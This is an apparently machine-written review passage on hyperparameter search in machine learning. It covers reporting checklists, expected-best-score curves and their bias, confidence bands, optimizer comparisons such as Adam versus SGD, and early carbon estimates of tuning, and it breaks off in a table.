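None of the 50 papers reported everything on the list. Of these, 74% gave at least some of the winning settings, which lets a reader rerun the winner. Only five papers (10%) gave the number of trials, and only four gave the ranges searched, so readers of the others could not tell whether the baselines had been tuned fairly. The sample is small and comes from one conference, but the gap between 74% and 10% is far too large to be due to chance.

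In 2020, natural language processing conferences adopted a version of the list and required authors to complete it when submitting a paper. Authors had to state whether the paper included each item, but could answer "no" to any of them. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 of these forms from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. For eight of the ten items, accepted papers had a higher reporting rate than the 2018 sample.

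This is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. Dodge and colleagues had read the 2018 papers themselves, while the later figures come from checklists that authors filled in about their own papers. At another conference, NeurIPS 2019, 38.8% of submissions claimed to provide code, but the share fell to 27.7% when counting only claims that at least one reviewer confirmed. Magnusson and colleagues also found that papers whose authors ticked "yes" to every item were accepted less often than the general trend would predict, and suspected that some of those authors had ticked the boxes without checking. Any improvement seems to have happened at once, since the answers barely changed over the year that the four conferences span.

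### The dispute over bias

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, accepted the idea of the curve but objected to how Dodge and colleagues estimated it. They proved that the formula gives too low a value on average for every budget above one trial, unless all trials score the same. The proof compares the formula with the subset average, which is 77.0 in the four-trial example. Every subset of $n$ trials is a random search of $n$ trials, so the subset average is correct on average, or unbiased, and the formula never exceeds it for any set of scores. The formula's bias shrinks toward zero as the number of trials grows while $n$ stays fixed. It is worst at the right-hand end of the curve, where $n$ is close to the number of trials and where authors usually compare methods.

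To see whether this mattered in practice, they ran about 150 trials each of two networks that sort news articles by topic, an LSTM and a simpler multilayer perceptron (MLP). They smoothed each network's scores into a distribution and simulated thousands of searches from it, so they knew the true curves. The LSTM was harder to tune but better after enough trials. When each search had 25 trials, the average estimate put the MLP ahead at budgets of 20 to 25 trials, although the LSTM was actually ahead.

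The likely reason is that the LSTM's scores varied far more than the MLP's. Drawing the same trial twice matters little when all the trials score about the same and a lot when they don't, so the bias penalises the method that is harder to tune. But the simulation may exaggerate the effect, because the smoothing spread the LSTM's scores so widely that some simulated values exceeded 1, the maximum of the accuracy measure.

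Tang and colleagues also objected to the bootstrap confidence intervals that Lucic and colleagues, among others, had put around the expected best score. In Tang and colleagues' simulations with 50 trials, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time contained it only about 70% of the time by $n = 20$. The bootstrap fails here because it can only reuse scores that the search has already found, and a longer search may well find a better one. Suppose the best of 50 trials is at the 98th percentile of what the method can do. Resampling the recorded scores can never produce a higher one, but another search of 50 trials would have a $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%, chance of beating it.

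They also found a notational error in the 2019 paper's equation for estimating $F$, which uses only the first $n$ trials instead of all $B$. In the example, with the trials in the order listed, the equation as written would give 71.5 for a budget of two and leave out the 75 and the 80. The published code used all the trials, so the error did not affect the results.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, the five researchers who made the original proposal, replied a year later in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021). They accepted the proof but argued that an estimator's error comes from variance as well as bias, where variance is how much the estimate changes from one search to the next. An estimator that is slightly low but varies little can be closer to the truth, on average, than an unbiased one that varies a lot.

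They compared three estimators, which differ in how they count the possible sets of $n$ trials:

- The original formula counts ordered draws and allows repeats. It gives 76.3 for the example at $n = 2$.
- Tang and colleagues' estimator counts sets without repeats and gives 77.0.
- A new one counts sets with repeats but ignores order. It gives 75.9, and Dodge and colleagues proved that it is even more biased than the original.

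Dodge and colleagues first compared the estimators in a simulation with 30 trials per search. The unbiased estimator had the highest variance and the new one had the lowest, but the original had the smallest mean squared error, which combines bias and variance. They then used real scores from 100 trials each of a CNN and a simpler network on the five-grade sentiment task. All three estimators gave the CNN the higher estimate at every budget. From these trials they drew smaller searches of 15 to 30 trials, tens of thousands of times, and counted how often each estimator ranked the two networks in the wrong order. The unbiased estimator did so most often, and they recommended keeping the original formula.

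This last test compared the networks at the full budget, where $n$ equals the number of trials and the unbiased estimate is just the best score observed. Although they did not draw this conclusion, the test therefore shows that the usual practice of comparing each network's best score picked the wrong network more often than comparing two smoothed estimates did. But it used only one pair of networks on one small data set.

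The two groups' results are compatible. In Tang and colleagues' case the curves cross, and an estimator that penalises the harder-to-tune method can misplace the crossing or miss it. In Dodge and colleagues' case one network is ahead throughout, so a small bias against both does no harm and a steady estimate helps. A researcher who has just finished a search usually doesn't know which case applies.

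### Confidence bands for the whole curve

The choice of estimator mattered less than chance in which trials were sampled. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, drew two samples of 25 trials from Tang and colleagues' scores for the LSTM and the MLP. In one sample, the LSTM moved ahead after 20 trials under the original formula and after 13 under the unbiased estimator. In the other, the LSTM never caught up under either estimator. A researcher with only one of these samples would have seen a clear answer and no sign that it was unreliable.

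Lourie and colleagues therefore wanted a confidence band, a range around the curve that contains the whole true curve with a stated probability. Their method starts by plotting the median best score instead of the mean. The median best of $k$ trials is the score $y$ at which $F(y)^k = 0.5$, which means

$$F(y) = 0.5^{1/k}$$

Each point on the median curve is therefore a percentile of the scores from single trials. It is the 50th percentile for one trial, the 87th for five trials, and the 98.6th for 50. Any band around $F$ can be converted directly into a band around the curve.

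Constructing a confidence band around $F$ is a standard problem in statistics. If a method's scores vary continuously, the true value of $F$ at the $i$-th lowest of $n$ scores follows a beta distribution with parameters $i$ and $n + 1 - i$, whatever the shape of the score distribution. Lourie and colleagues take an interval from this beta distribution at each recorded score, then use simulation to find how much to widen the intervals so that they all contain the true values of $F$ at once with the chosen probability.

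The choice of band around $F$ makes a large difference because the tuning curve depends on the top few percent of scores. The best-known simple band has the same width everywhere, and for 48 trials at 80% confidence it extends 0.155 either side of the estimate. The best score observed might therefore be only at the 84.5th percentile, which is the median best score of about four trials, so this band sets no upper limit on the curve beyond four trials. The beta intervals are narrower at the extremes and set an upper limit for up to about eight trials.

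In simulations based on 1,024 real trials for each of two language models, the bands contained the true median curve as often as they should have. Lourie and colleagues also repeated Tang and colleagues' bootstrap test, using a smoothing method that kept the scores between 0 and 1, but the bootstrap still failed badly with every estimator they tried.

Their main example compares DeBERTaV3, a pretrained language model, with its predecessor DeBERTa on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Each model got 48 random trials over five hyperparameters. They suggest calling the evidence weak if one method's band excludes the other's estimated curve, fair if each band excludes the other's curve, and strong if the bands don't overlap over a substantial part of the budget. DeBERTaV3 reached high accuracy within two to six trials, and they called the evidence that it beats DeBERTa strong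 for all budgets. That seems a little too broad, since 48 trials put an upper limit on DeBERTa's curve only for budgets of up to about eight trials.

A team needs about $6.25k$ trials for a band that bounds the first $k$ points of the curve at 80% confidence, so covering a budget of 50 takes more than 300. Published work typically uses fewer than 50 trials. With that few, a correctly computed band is fairly informative about a search of five trials but almost uninformative about the full search the team ran.

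### Independent trials and the search space

Every version of the curve assumes that the trials are independent draws from one distribution. Random search satisfies this assumption, but adaptive methods such as Bayesian optimization and manual tuning do not. Hyperband also breaks it, because it compares trials with one another to decide which to stop. Lourie and colleagues point out that a team can avoid this problem by fixing the stopping thresholds before the search begins. They suggest random search for comparing methods and any algorithm the team likes for finding the final settings. This is sensible, but a team that follows it may have to search twice.

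The curve also depends on the search space, and a method looks easier to tune when its ranges are narrow and well placed. If the researcher in the four-trial example had set tighter ranges that excluded the settings scoring 70 and 72, the expected score of a single trial would rise from 74.3 to 77.5 with no change to the method. Giving two methods the same number of trials does not fix this. Dodge and colleagues doubted that any simple rule could, because years of other people's experience have already narrowed the ranges for popular methods, and nobody can measure how much that experience has helped. The problem is especially serious in comparisons of optimizers. Publishing the ranges at least lets readers judge them, but this was the item the 2018 papers reported least.

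Finally, the curve describes validation scores, which flatter the winner of any search.

### Beyond the last trial

Dodge and colleagues made no claims about budgets larger than the one a team had run. Their curve levels off towards the best score observed whether or not the method has stopped improving, so a flat curve is not evidence that the search is finished. In the four-trial example, the formula approaches 80 as $n$ grows, even if the fifth trial would have scored 90.

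To go further, a researcher has to assume something about the shape of the scores. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* supplies a reason for one particular shape. Close to the best settings, the loss (the error measure that training reduces) rises like the sides of a bowl as a hyperparameter moves away from its ideal value. The share of the search space with a loss of $y$ or lower then follows from the volume of the bowl:

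$$F(y) = \left(\frac{y - \alpha}{\beta - \alpha}\right)^{\gamma/2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the lowest loss any settings can reach, $\beta$ controls how much of the search space gives a loss near that minimum, and $\gamma$ is the effective number of hyperparameters. The full version adds random variation between runs with identical settings.

Leaving that variation aside, the gap between the best loss found after $k$ trials and the lowest possible loss is proportional to $k^{-2/\gamma}$. Doubling the number of trials cuts this gap to a quarter with one effective hyperparameter ($\gamma = 1$), to half with two, and to about 70% with four. This is why some methods seem fully tuned after ten trials while others keep improving after hundreds.

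The paper tests the formula on a small language model, a fine-tuned text classifier and an image classifier, with 1,024 trials of each. The formula closely fitted the best 34% to 57% of the trials. A more practical test predicted the rest of the curve from only 48 trials in each set. The earlier assumption-free bands gave no upper limit after eight trials, while the new ones continued past 48. Extending the bands this far depends on the bowl shape holding and on the ranges containing the best settings. The researcher also has to choose by eye where the bowl begins.

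### How many trials are enough

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, used this kind of analysis on scaling laws, formulas that predict how a language model's loss falls as the model and its training data grow. Other researchers had concluded that the laws become unreliable in small models. Lourie and colleagues fitted a law to models with 4 to 34 million weights, using different numbers of random trials at each size. With 4 trials they saw no law, and with 16 the scores were too noisy to fit one, so a team that stopped there could easily have concluded that no law existed. With 64 trials a law appeared but predicted larger models poorly, and with 256 it became accurate.

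Small models needed so many trials because few settings suited them. Only 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss for the 4-million-weight model, compared with 28.1% for a 134-million-weight model. By the same arithmetic that gives the 60-trial rule, a 95% chance of at least one such result takes 37 trials for the small model and 10 for the larger one. But 65,536 runs of the 4-million-weight model take only about as much compute as one run of a billion-weight model. Lourie and colleagues caution that a different way of scaling the hyperparameters with model size might change the pattern.

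The largest direct test of the question concerns robot control and video games. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, compared ten algorithms that learn to act only from recorded behaviour. They ran five on all 114 data sets and the other five only on the 57 for continuous control, such as moving a simulated robot. With up to 200 trials for each pairing of algorithm and data set, the study took almost a million GPU-hours. They then checked how few trials would have produced the same best scores and the same ranking of algorithms as the full search.

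On the continuous-control tasks, most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms still depended on the budget after the scores had begun to level off. On the Atari games, the ranking mostly settled after 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising.

Omi and colleagues recommend 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise, which is reasonable for a team that wants a good controller. But their continuous-control results suggest that this may be too few to support a paper's claim that one algorithm beats another.

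## 2019 to 2021: optimizer rankings reverse when the search changes

An optimizer is the rule that updates a network's weights during training. The longest dispute about how search affects optimizer rankings concerns two kinds of optimizer. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes a gradient for each weight, which measures how the error changes as that weight changes, and moves every weight against its gradient at the same learning rate. Adaptive methods, of which Adam is the most popular, divide each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones.

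### Adam against SGD in 2017

Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, compared SGD and SGD with momentum, which carries over part of each previous step, to three adaptive methods: AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam. They tested the methods on classifying small photographs from CIFAR-10, predicting the next character of *War and Peace*, and two kinds of sentence parsing.

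They tuned each optimizer's initial learning rate and the schedule for lowering it during training. The grid had at least five learning rates, and they extended it whenever the best value was at its edge. All other settings stayed at the software's defaults.

On CIFAR-10, SGD reached a test error of 7.65% and the best adaptive method, RMSProp, 9.60%. Other gaps were smaller. On one parsing task, SGD scored 91.24 and Adam 91.11 on a standard accuracy measure, and Adam reached its score after 6 epochs, while SGD took 18 to match it. Wilson and colleagues concluded that adaptive methods do worse on new data even when they fit the training data as well or better. They also found that Adam needed as much tuning as SGD, contrary to the common belief that its default settings are good enough.

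They supported this with a constructed example. Each data point has one feature equal to its label (+1 or −1), two features that always equal 1, and a few features unique to that point. An adaptive method gives the weights on all these features the same magnitude. On a new point with label $y$, only the first three features matter, so its prediction is proportional to $y + 2$, which is positive for both labels. The adaptive method therefore labels every new point positive, while SGD classifies them all correctly unless positive examples are rare in the training data.

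The example leaves out epsilon ($\varepsilon$), a small constant that Adam adds to the quantity it divides by, originally to prevent division by zero. Wilson and colleagues also left it at its usual default of $10^{-8}$ in their experiments.

### When one optimizer contains another

Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, replied that epsilon changes what kind of optimizer Adam is. The three update rules below are for a single weight $\theta$ with gradient $g$, and omit a correction that Adam applies in its first steps.

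$$\text{SGD:}\quad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g$$

$$\text{Momentum:}\quad v \leftarrow \gamma v + g, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, v$$

$$\text{Adam:}\quad m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1) g, \quad s \leftarrow \beta_2 s + (1-\beta_2) g^2, \quad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \frac{m}{\sqrt{s} + \varepsilon}$$

$\eta$ and $\alpha$ are learning rates, $\gamma$ sets how much of the previous step carries over into the next one with momentum, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how quickly old gradients lose weight in Adam.

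An optimizer $\mathcal{M}$ is a special case of $\mathcal{N}$, written $\mathcal{M} \subseteq \mathcal{N}$, if $\mathcal{N}$ can imitate it as closely as anyone likes. Formally, for every hyperparameter setting $\phi$ of $\mathcal{M}$ there must be a sequence of settings $\psi^1, \psi^2, \dots$ of $\mathcal{N}$ such that

$$\lim_{i \to \infty} \mathcal{N}(H_t, \psi^i_t) = \mathcal{M}(H_t, \phi_t)$$

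at every step $t$ and for every history $H_t$ of earlier weights, losses and gradients.

SGD is a special case of momentum, because setting $\gamma = 0$ turns the momentum rule into the SGD rule. Showing that momentum is a special case of Adam takes a little more work. Set $\beta_1 = \gamma$ and $\beta_2 = 0$, so that $\sqrt{s}$ is just $|g|$, and set the learning rate to $\alpha = \varepsilon\eta/(1-\gamma)$. Adam's step becomes

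$$\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma} \cdot \frac{m}{|g|/\varepsilon + 1}$$

As epsilon grows, $|g|/\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero and the step approaches $\eta m/(1-\gamma)$. Since $m$ equals $(1-\gamma)v$, this is $\eta v$, the momentum step.

For example, if two weights have gradients of 0.001 and 0.1, and averages over earlier steps are ignored, SGD moves the second weight 100 times as far as the first. Adam with an epsilon of $10^{-8}$ moves both the same distance. With an epsilon of 0.1 it moves the second about 50 times as far, and with an epsilon of 100 about 99.9 times as far. The learning rate has to rise along with epsilon, or the steps become tiny.

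A more general optimizer therefore cannot lose to its special case if the tuning is unlimited. Some Adam settings score arbitrarily close to the best momentum settings, and others may score higher. The guarantee covers only the measure being tuned, and it does not specify how many trials are needed to find those settings. Choi and colleagues acknowledged that the necessary values might be so extreme or so rare that the hierarchy had no practical importance, and ran experiments to test this.

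### Tuning every setting

They compared six optimizers: SGD, momentum, Nesterov momentum (a variant that looks one step ahead), RMSProp, Adam and NAdam, which combines Adam with Nesterov momentum. The main experiment covered four workloads, each a network paired with a data set. To estimate the average result of one search, they ran five times as many trials as a search uses and resampled them.

| Workload | Trials in one search | Trials run per optimizer |
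|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 100 | 500 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 500 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet (over a million photographs) | 50 | 250 |
| Transformer, LM1B (a billion-word text collection) | 50 | 250 |

The six optimizers required 9,000 training runs, not counting the searches that set the ranges. Each trial varied all the optimizer's settings and the learning-rate schedule.

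No optimizer did worse than any of its special cases, within the error bars. On ResNet-32, all six optimizers performed about the same, but on the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, Adam needed 60% as many steps as momentum to reach a target error and a quarter as many as SGD to reach SGD's final result. Adam, NAdam and RMSProp are not special cases of one another, so the hierarchy does not predict how they rank, and none of the three was clearly best.

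The best epsilon varied by ten orders of magnitude across the four workloads. On ImageNet, NAdam with an epsilon of 9,475 reached a validation accuracy of 77.1%. The best published result with standard image processing had been 76.5%, using momentum. This shows that a huge epsilon can give excellent results, but it is weak evidence that NAdam beats momentum, because it compares the best result of a large search with another team's published result.

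Choi and colleagues then reran earlier comparisons. Using Wilson and colleagues' code for VGG-16, an image-recognition network, and the original grid of learning rates, they reproduced the original result, in which RMSProp and Adam did worse. When they also tuned epsilon and the momentum setting, all four optimizers they tested reached nearly the same test error. This took 40 trials per optimizer, 24 to find good ranges and 16 within them, whereas the original grid had six learning rates each for SGD and Adam.

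Adam caught up by becoming effectively the same as momentum. The final search drew its epsilon from between $10^6$ and $10^{10}$, where the gradient in Adam's denominator hardly matters. This suggests that adaptive steps do not help on this network, which would leave part of the 2017 finding intact. But Choi and colleagues also closed the gap in their own code with epsilon still at its default. Tuning a different learning-rate schedule was enough to make all the optimizers perform equally well.

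They found a similar reversal on two tasks from DeepOBS, a 2019 suite of test problems for optimizers. When they tuned only the learning rate, Adam did worse than momentum on a CIFAR-100 image network, and SGD was slightly ahead of both on *War and Peace*. When they tuned everything, Adam did best on both tasks, followed by momentum and then SGD.

### The budget hidden in a search space

Choi and colleagues gave each optimizer its own search space for each workload because settings with the same name can mean different things in different optimizers, so identical ranges can favour one of them. Nesterov momentum, for instance, tolerates larger momentum values than ordinary momentum does. The researchers usually ran one set of trials over wide ranges, then narrowed the ranges around the good results, and repeated this where the first choice turned out badly.

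Narrowing the search space was equivalent to running many more trials. For NAdam on Fashion-MNIST, the range for epsilon shrank from 20 orders of magnitude ($10^{-10}$ to $10^{10}$) to four ($10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$), and the range for the learning rate divided by epsilon shrank from six orders of magnitude to two. Only one trial in fifteen from the initial space would land inside the final one, so 100 trials in the final space cover it as densely as 1,500 in the initial space would. For SGD on the same task, the range for the learning rate shrank from four orders of magnitude to two, so matching the density of the final space would take only twice as many trials in the initial one.

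These factors overstate the saving if good settings also exist outside the final ranges. Still, the preparation helped NAdam far more than SGD, because NAdam has more settings to narrow. Choi and colleagues later noted that fewer than 20 trials would often have given similar results, but this applies only to searches that start from the final ranges.

They published both sets of ranges, but conceded that the effort behind them "cannot easily be quantified" because earlier experience had already shaped the ranges, the same reason Dodge and colleagues gave. A paper that reports "50 trials per method" therefore leaves out the earlier work that shaped its search ranges.

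### The best optimizer for a small budget

Prabhu Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, define an optimizer as an update rule together with a probability distribution from which to draw its settings, and require that distribution to be the same for every task. They then use the expected-maximum formula of Dodge and colleagues to estimate how well each optimizer does, on average, after a given number of random trials.

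Inventors of optimizers rarely supply such distributions, so the researchers estimated them. They ran a random search over wide ranges on each DeepOBS task, kept the settings that came within 20% of the best result, and fitted one distribution per hyperparameter across all the tasks. They left this step out of the budget because other people can reuse the distributions. But eight of their nine test tasks also came from DeepOBS, so the distributions already contained information about those tasks. Only the ninth, classifying IMDb film reviews, was new.

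They compared several versions of SGD with two versions of Adam, one with four tuned settings and one with only the learning rate tuned. The table's score averages the best result found at each budget, with more weight on small budgets. The SGD column shows a version that tuned only the learning rate and kept momentum and weight decay fixed.

| Task | Adam, learning rate only | Adam, four settings | SGD, learning rate only |
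|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (accuracy, %) | 78.8 | 77.3 | 81.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (accuracy, %) | 42.0 | 38.1 | 38.8 |
| SVHN, house numbers (accuracy, %) | 95.3 | 94.5 | 95.3 |
| IMDb reviews (accuracy, %) | 85.9 | 83.4 | 78.7 |
| *War and Peace* (accuracy, %) | 56.9 | 54.2 | 53.9 |
| MNIST image generator (loss, lower is better) | 28.9 | 33.1 | 54.0 |

Adam with only the learning rate tuned was rarely far from the best, and it beat Adam with four settings tuned on all nine tasks. Prabhu Teja S and colleagues estimated a 58% chance that it would be the best choice on a random task, against 17% or less for each of three rivals. Averaged over the tasks, the SGD versions were about 20% behind it in small searches and 10% behind in large ones. Judging by the table, a few tasks where SGD did very badly seem to account for much of that gap.

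Tuning all four of Adam's settings became more useful as the budget grew. On the classification tasks, the simpler version was better on average for budgets of up to 16 trials. With larger budgets, the four-setting version overtook it on some tasks and came within 2% to 3% of it across all tasks. But the four-setting version was still riskier, because its poorer searches remained much worse than the simpler version's.

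They explained the result by plotting score against learning rate. On several tasks, Adam scored close to its best over a wider range of learning rates than SGD did, so a randomly chosen learning rate was more likely to work well. Measuring the budget in computing time instead of trials gave almost the same results.

Training stopped when the validation loss had not improved for more than two epochs, which may have hurt SGD because it often improves late. In Wilson and colleagues' parsing experiment, Adam peaked at epoch 6 and SGD at epoch 31. The search also drew each setting independently, although good momentum values and good learning rates depend on each other. A version of SGD that accounted for this dependence did better in small searches but stayed well behind Adam.

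### Fifteen optimizers at four budgets

Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2020) ran a much broader comparison in *Descending through a Crowded Valley*. They listed more than a hundred published optimizers, chose fifteen popular ones, and tested them on the eight DeepOBS problems with four learning-rate schedules. The budgets were a single run with default settings and 25, 50 and 75 random trials. They retrained the best setting from each search with ten random seeds. The study took 53,760 runs.

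No optimizer was best on every task. Adam was consistently decent, and newer methods did not reliably improve on it. Compared with default settings, 50 tuning trials improved results by a median of 3.4%, and 75 trials plus a schedule with a warm-up and a cool-down improved them by 5.2%. Schmidt and colleagues also found that running several optimizers at their defaults and keeping the best did about as well as tuning a single one. They cautioned that this might not hold for Transformers or GANs, which they did not test.

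These are their test accuracies for the CIFAR-100 network:

| Search | Adam | Momentum | Nesterov momentum | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 trials, constant learning rate | 53.0% | 56.0% | 57.8% | 51.5% |
| 75 trials, constant learning rate | 54.8% | 56.2% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| 50 trials, cosine schedule | 55.1% | 63.4% | 63.6% | 42.3% |
| 75 trials, warm-up and cool-down | 58.5% | 62.8% | 63.3% | 31.4% |

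Adam does worse than momentum in every row, by between 1 and 8 points, yet Choi and colleagues found Adam ahead on the same network and data set after full tuning. Schmidt and colleagues tuned Adam's learning rate and both of its averaging settings but fixed epsilon at $10^{-8}$, which prevents Adam from imitating momentum. They also used schedules with fixed shapes, while Choi and colleagues tuned the schedule. Either difference could explain the reversal. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledged the first, writing that an Adam with a tuned epsilon is effectively a different optimizer from one without.

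SGD's low averages in the last two rows have another cause. The search tested each setting on a single seed and sometimes chose a setting that failed on other seeds. The standard deviation of SGD's accuracy over the ten seeds was 27 points in one row and 30 in the other.

Selecting on one seed can also make a larger budget give a worse result. On a CIFAR-10 network with a constant learning rate, a recent optimizer that combines Lookahead and RAdam ranked first of fifteen after 25 trials, with 84.7% accuracy. After 75 trials it ranked eighth, with 83.0%. Schmidt and colleagues also repeated the whole search for two optimizers with new seeds. They found that small differences in the search could change rankings on individual problems, but that these changes tended to average out over all eight.

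### Honest searches with opposite conclusions

Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, treated these reversals as a problem of logic. They repeated Wilson and colleagues' VGG-16 experiment, searching a grid of learning rates with Adam's other settings at their defaults, and Adam did worse than SGD and momentum. When they added epsilon to Adam's search, all three did equally well. Both searches were reasonable, and both comparisons passed a significance test. That test measures variation between runs of the chosen settings, so it cannot show that another search would have chosen different ones.

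In their other example, they trained an LSTM on Wikitext-2 with ordinary and Nesterov momentum, using two grids of learning rates. Ordinary momentum won on the grid of 10, 20, 30 and 40, while Nesterov momentum won on the grid of 1, 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 40. The longer grid contains the shorter one, so Nesterov momentum probably gained more from the added values. Most papers would not draw attention to the spacing of a grid, and few readers would expect it to decide such a comparison.

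Cooper and colleagues call this "hyperparameter deception", though it requires no intent to deceive. To make the idea precise, they imagine a demon, borrowed from Descartes, that wants a researcher to believe a false or unfounded conclusion. The demon can choose any permitted search space and random seed, run as many searches as fit in a time $t$, and delete the results it dislikes. The demon represents the worst case of choices that researchers normally make by habit or accident.

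Let $p$ be a claim such as "SGD beats Adam". Write $\mathcal{B}p$ for "the researcher concludes $p$", and $\Diamond_t$ for "the demon can reliably bring about within time $t$". A way of drawing conclusions is safe if

$$\neg\,(\Diamond_t \mathcal{B}p \,\wedge\, \Diamond_t \mathcal{B}\neg p)$$

The demon must not be able to produce both the conclusion and its opposite. Wilson and colleagues' experiment fails this test because one grid leads to $p$ and the other to not-$p$.

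A safe rule always exists, and it can be built from an ordinary researcher who believes whatever the best trials suggest. A sceptical researcher accepts $p$ only if the ordinary one would accept it and the demon could not have led the ordinary one to not-$p$ within time $t$. If the demon could make the sceptic believe $p$ on one occasion and not-$p$ on another, the first belief would require that the ordinary researcher could not reach not-$p$ within time $t$, and the second would require that the ordinary researcher did. These requirements contradict each other, so the demon cannot do both.

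The proof is sound, but the guarantee is modest. It covers consistency and not truth, as Cooper and colleagues state, and a researcher who never concludes anything would also satisfy it. Checking what a demon could do is usually impractical as well, so they proposed a version for random search. The researcher runs $K \times R$ trials, splits them into $R$ groups of $K$, and accepts a conclusion only if every group supports it. They proved that this is safe if

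$$R \ge \sqrt{\frac{t\, e^{\gamma K}}{K}}$$

In this formula, $\gamma$ limits how much the permitted search distributions can differ. The required effort grows only with the square root of the demon's time, but the other factor is large. Suppose no permitted distribution makes any setting more than twice as likely as another does, so that $e^{\gamma} = 2$, and each group has ten trials. If one trial takes one unit of time, defending against a demon with time for 10,000 trials takes about 1,012 groups, or just over 10,000 trials. The honest researcher has an advantage only if the demon's budget is larger than this. The condition also excludes the search behind the original reversal, because fixing epsilon gives every other value a probability of zero, which no finite $\gamma$ allows.

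Their experiment therefore used a looser rule. They ran 200 random trials for each of SGD, momentum and Adam, drew 11 at a time, took the majority verdict, and repeated this 10,000 times. They accepted a conclusion only if at least a chosen share of the verdicts agreed. SGD did not beat Adam in 78.8% of the verdicts, and momentum did not in 83.2%. With a threshold of 75%, they concluded that neither beats Adam. With 80%, they could conclude this only for momentum, and with 90%, for neither.

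That is a sensible way to report a close result, but the search space had already settled much of the outcome. Cooper and colleagues had shifted the range for epsilon upwards until Adam's performance began to fall, ending with values between $10^{10}$ and $10^{12}$. With epsilon that large, Adam is practically identical to momentum, so a test of whether momentum beats it was unlikely to find a large difference. They recommend that researchers explain how they chose their ranges and make them wide enough to include values where performance gets worse. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) restates the argument and repeats the caution that no single defence suits every task.

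### How far the findings conflict

Most of the apparent contradictions disappear when each claim specifies the hyperparameter search used. "Adam with its default epsilon does worse than SGD on VGG-16 under this schedule" and "Adam with a tuned epsilon does as well as SGD" can both be true. Wilson and colleagues' broader claim that adaptive methods generalise worse does not hold, since one fair search in which Adam matches SGD is enough to contradict it. Cooper and colleagues observe that a narrower claim in 2017 might have avoided the problem.

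Choi and colleagues' advice suits a team that repeatedly trains similar models. The team can find good ranges once and reuse them, so tuning the extra settings takes little extra compute, and on a Transformer the saving in training steps is large. Their approach is also right for testing a claim that a kind of optimizer is inherently inferior, because the claim has to hold for its best settings. Prabhu Teja S and colleagues give better advice to somebody with a new problem, a dozen trials and no idea which ranges will work. A slightly better optimum is of little use to that person if most searches miss it. Schmidt and colleagues fairly compare optimizers as their inventors present them, which shows users what to expect but is a poor test of what the update rules can do.

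The two groups still disagree about how many trials are enough to tune every setting of an adaptive method. Choi and colleagues recommend doing so when a team can afford tens of trials. Prabhu Teja S and colleagues consider tuning only the learning rate safer, even with relatively large budgets. They object that Choi and colleagues chose search ranges separately for each problem, which assumes knowledge a newcomer would not have. The fifteenfold narrowing for NAdam supports this objection, but it does not contradict the finding that good settings exist and that an experienced team can reach them.

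None of these studies counts the whole search. Choi and colleagues leave out the initial trials and the experience behind them, Prabhu Teja S and colleagues leave out the calibration, Schmidt and colleagues start from ranges that the optimizers' inventors suggested, and Cooper and colleagues leave out the runs that located the range for epsilon. AlgoPerf, a later optimizer benchmark, partly addresses this by requiring entrants to commit to one search space for all its tasks.

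## 2019 to 2022: the first carbon estimates of search, and their correction

The optimizer studies left some of their own trials out of their budgets, and few researchers at the time knew how much electricity such trials used. When Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) wrote *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, they knew of no earlier analysis of the computation that goes into developing and tuning language-processing models. They published two figures. One, extrapolated from a search that a Google team had run, became widely known but was about 88 times too high. The other, based on the logs of their own project, remains valid.

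### An extrapolation from one architecture search

The Google team had used neural architecture search, in which a program trains many candidate network designs and keeps the best, to improve the Transformer for machine translation. The team named the winning design the Evolved Transformer. It reported that the candidates had trained for a total of 979 million steps but did not report the energy used.

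Strubell and colleagues filled the gap by assuming that each step took as much computing as a step of the large version of the standard Transformer, which takes 84 hours on eight P100 GPUs to train for 300,000 steps. They ran the Transformer's public code, sampled the power that the GPU, processor and memory drew, and estimated that an eight-GPU machine would draw about 1,515 watts. The rest is multiplication:

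- Time: 979,000,000 ÷ 300,000 × 84 ≈ 274,120 hours on the eight-GPU machine
- Energy at the machine: 274,120 × 1.515 ≈ 415,000 kWh
- With a PUE of 1.58, the world average for data centres in 2018: about 656,000 kWh
- Emissions at the US average of 0.954 pounds per kWh: 626,155 pounds, or 284 tonnes of CO2e

They compared this with the lifetime emissions of an average car, including its fuel, which they estimated at 126,000 pounds. The search therefore appeared to have emitted about as much as five cars, for a gain of 0.1 points on the standard measure of translation quality.

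### The log of a real project

For the other figure, Strubell and colleagues went through the records of every training job behind a model they had published in 2018, which labels the grammatical structure of a sentence and identifies who did what to whom. Over 172 days, the team ran 123 small grid searches, totaling 4,789 jobs. The shortest job crashed after three minutes, and the longest ran for nine days. Together the jobs took 9,998 GPU-days, or about 27 years on one GPU, equivalent to 58 GPUs running continuously throughout the project.

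| Stage | Jobs | GPU-hours | Electricity | Cloud rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training one model | 1 | 120 | $5 | $52–$175 |
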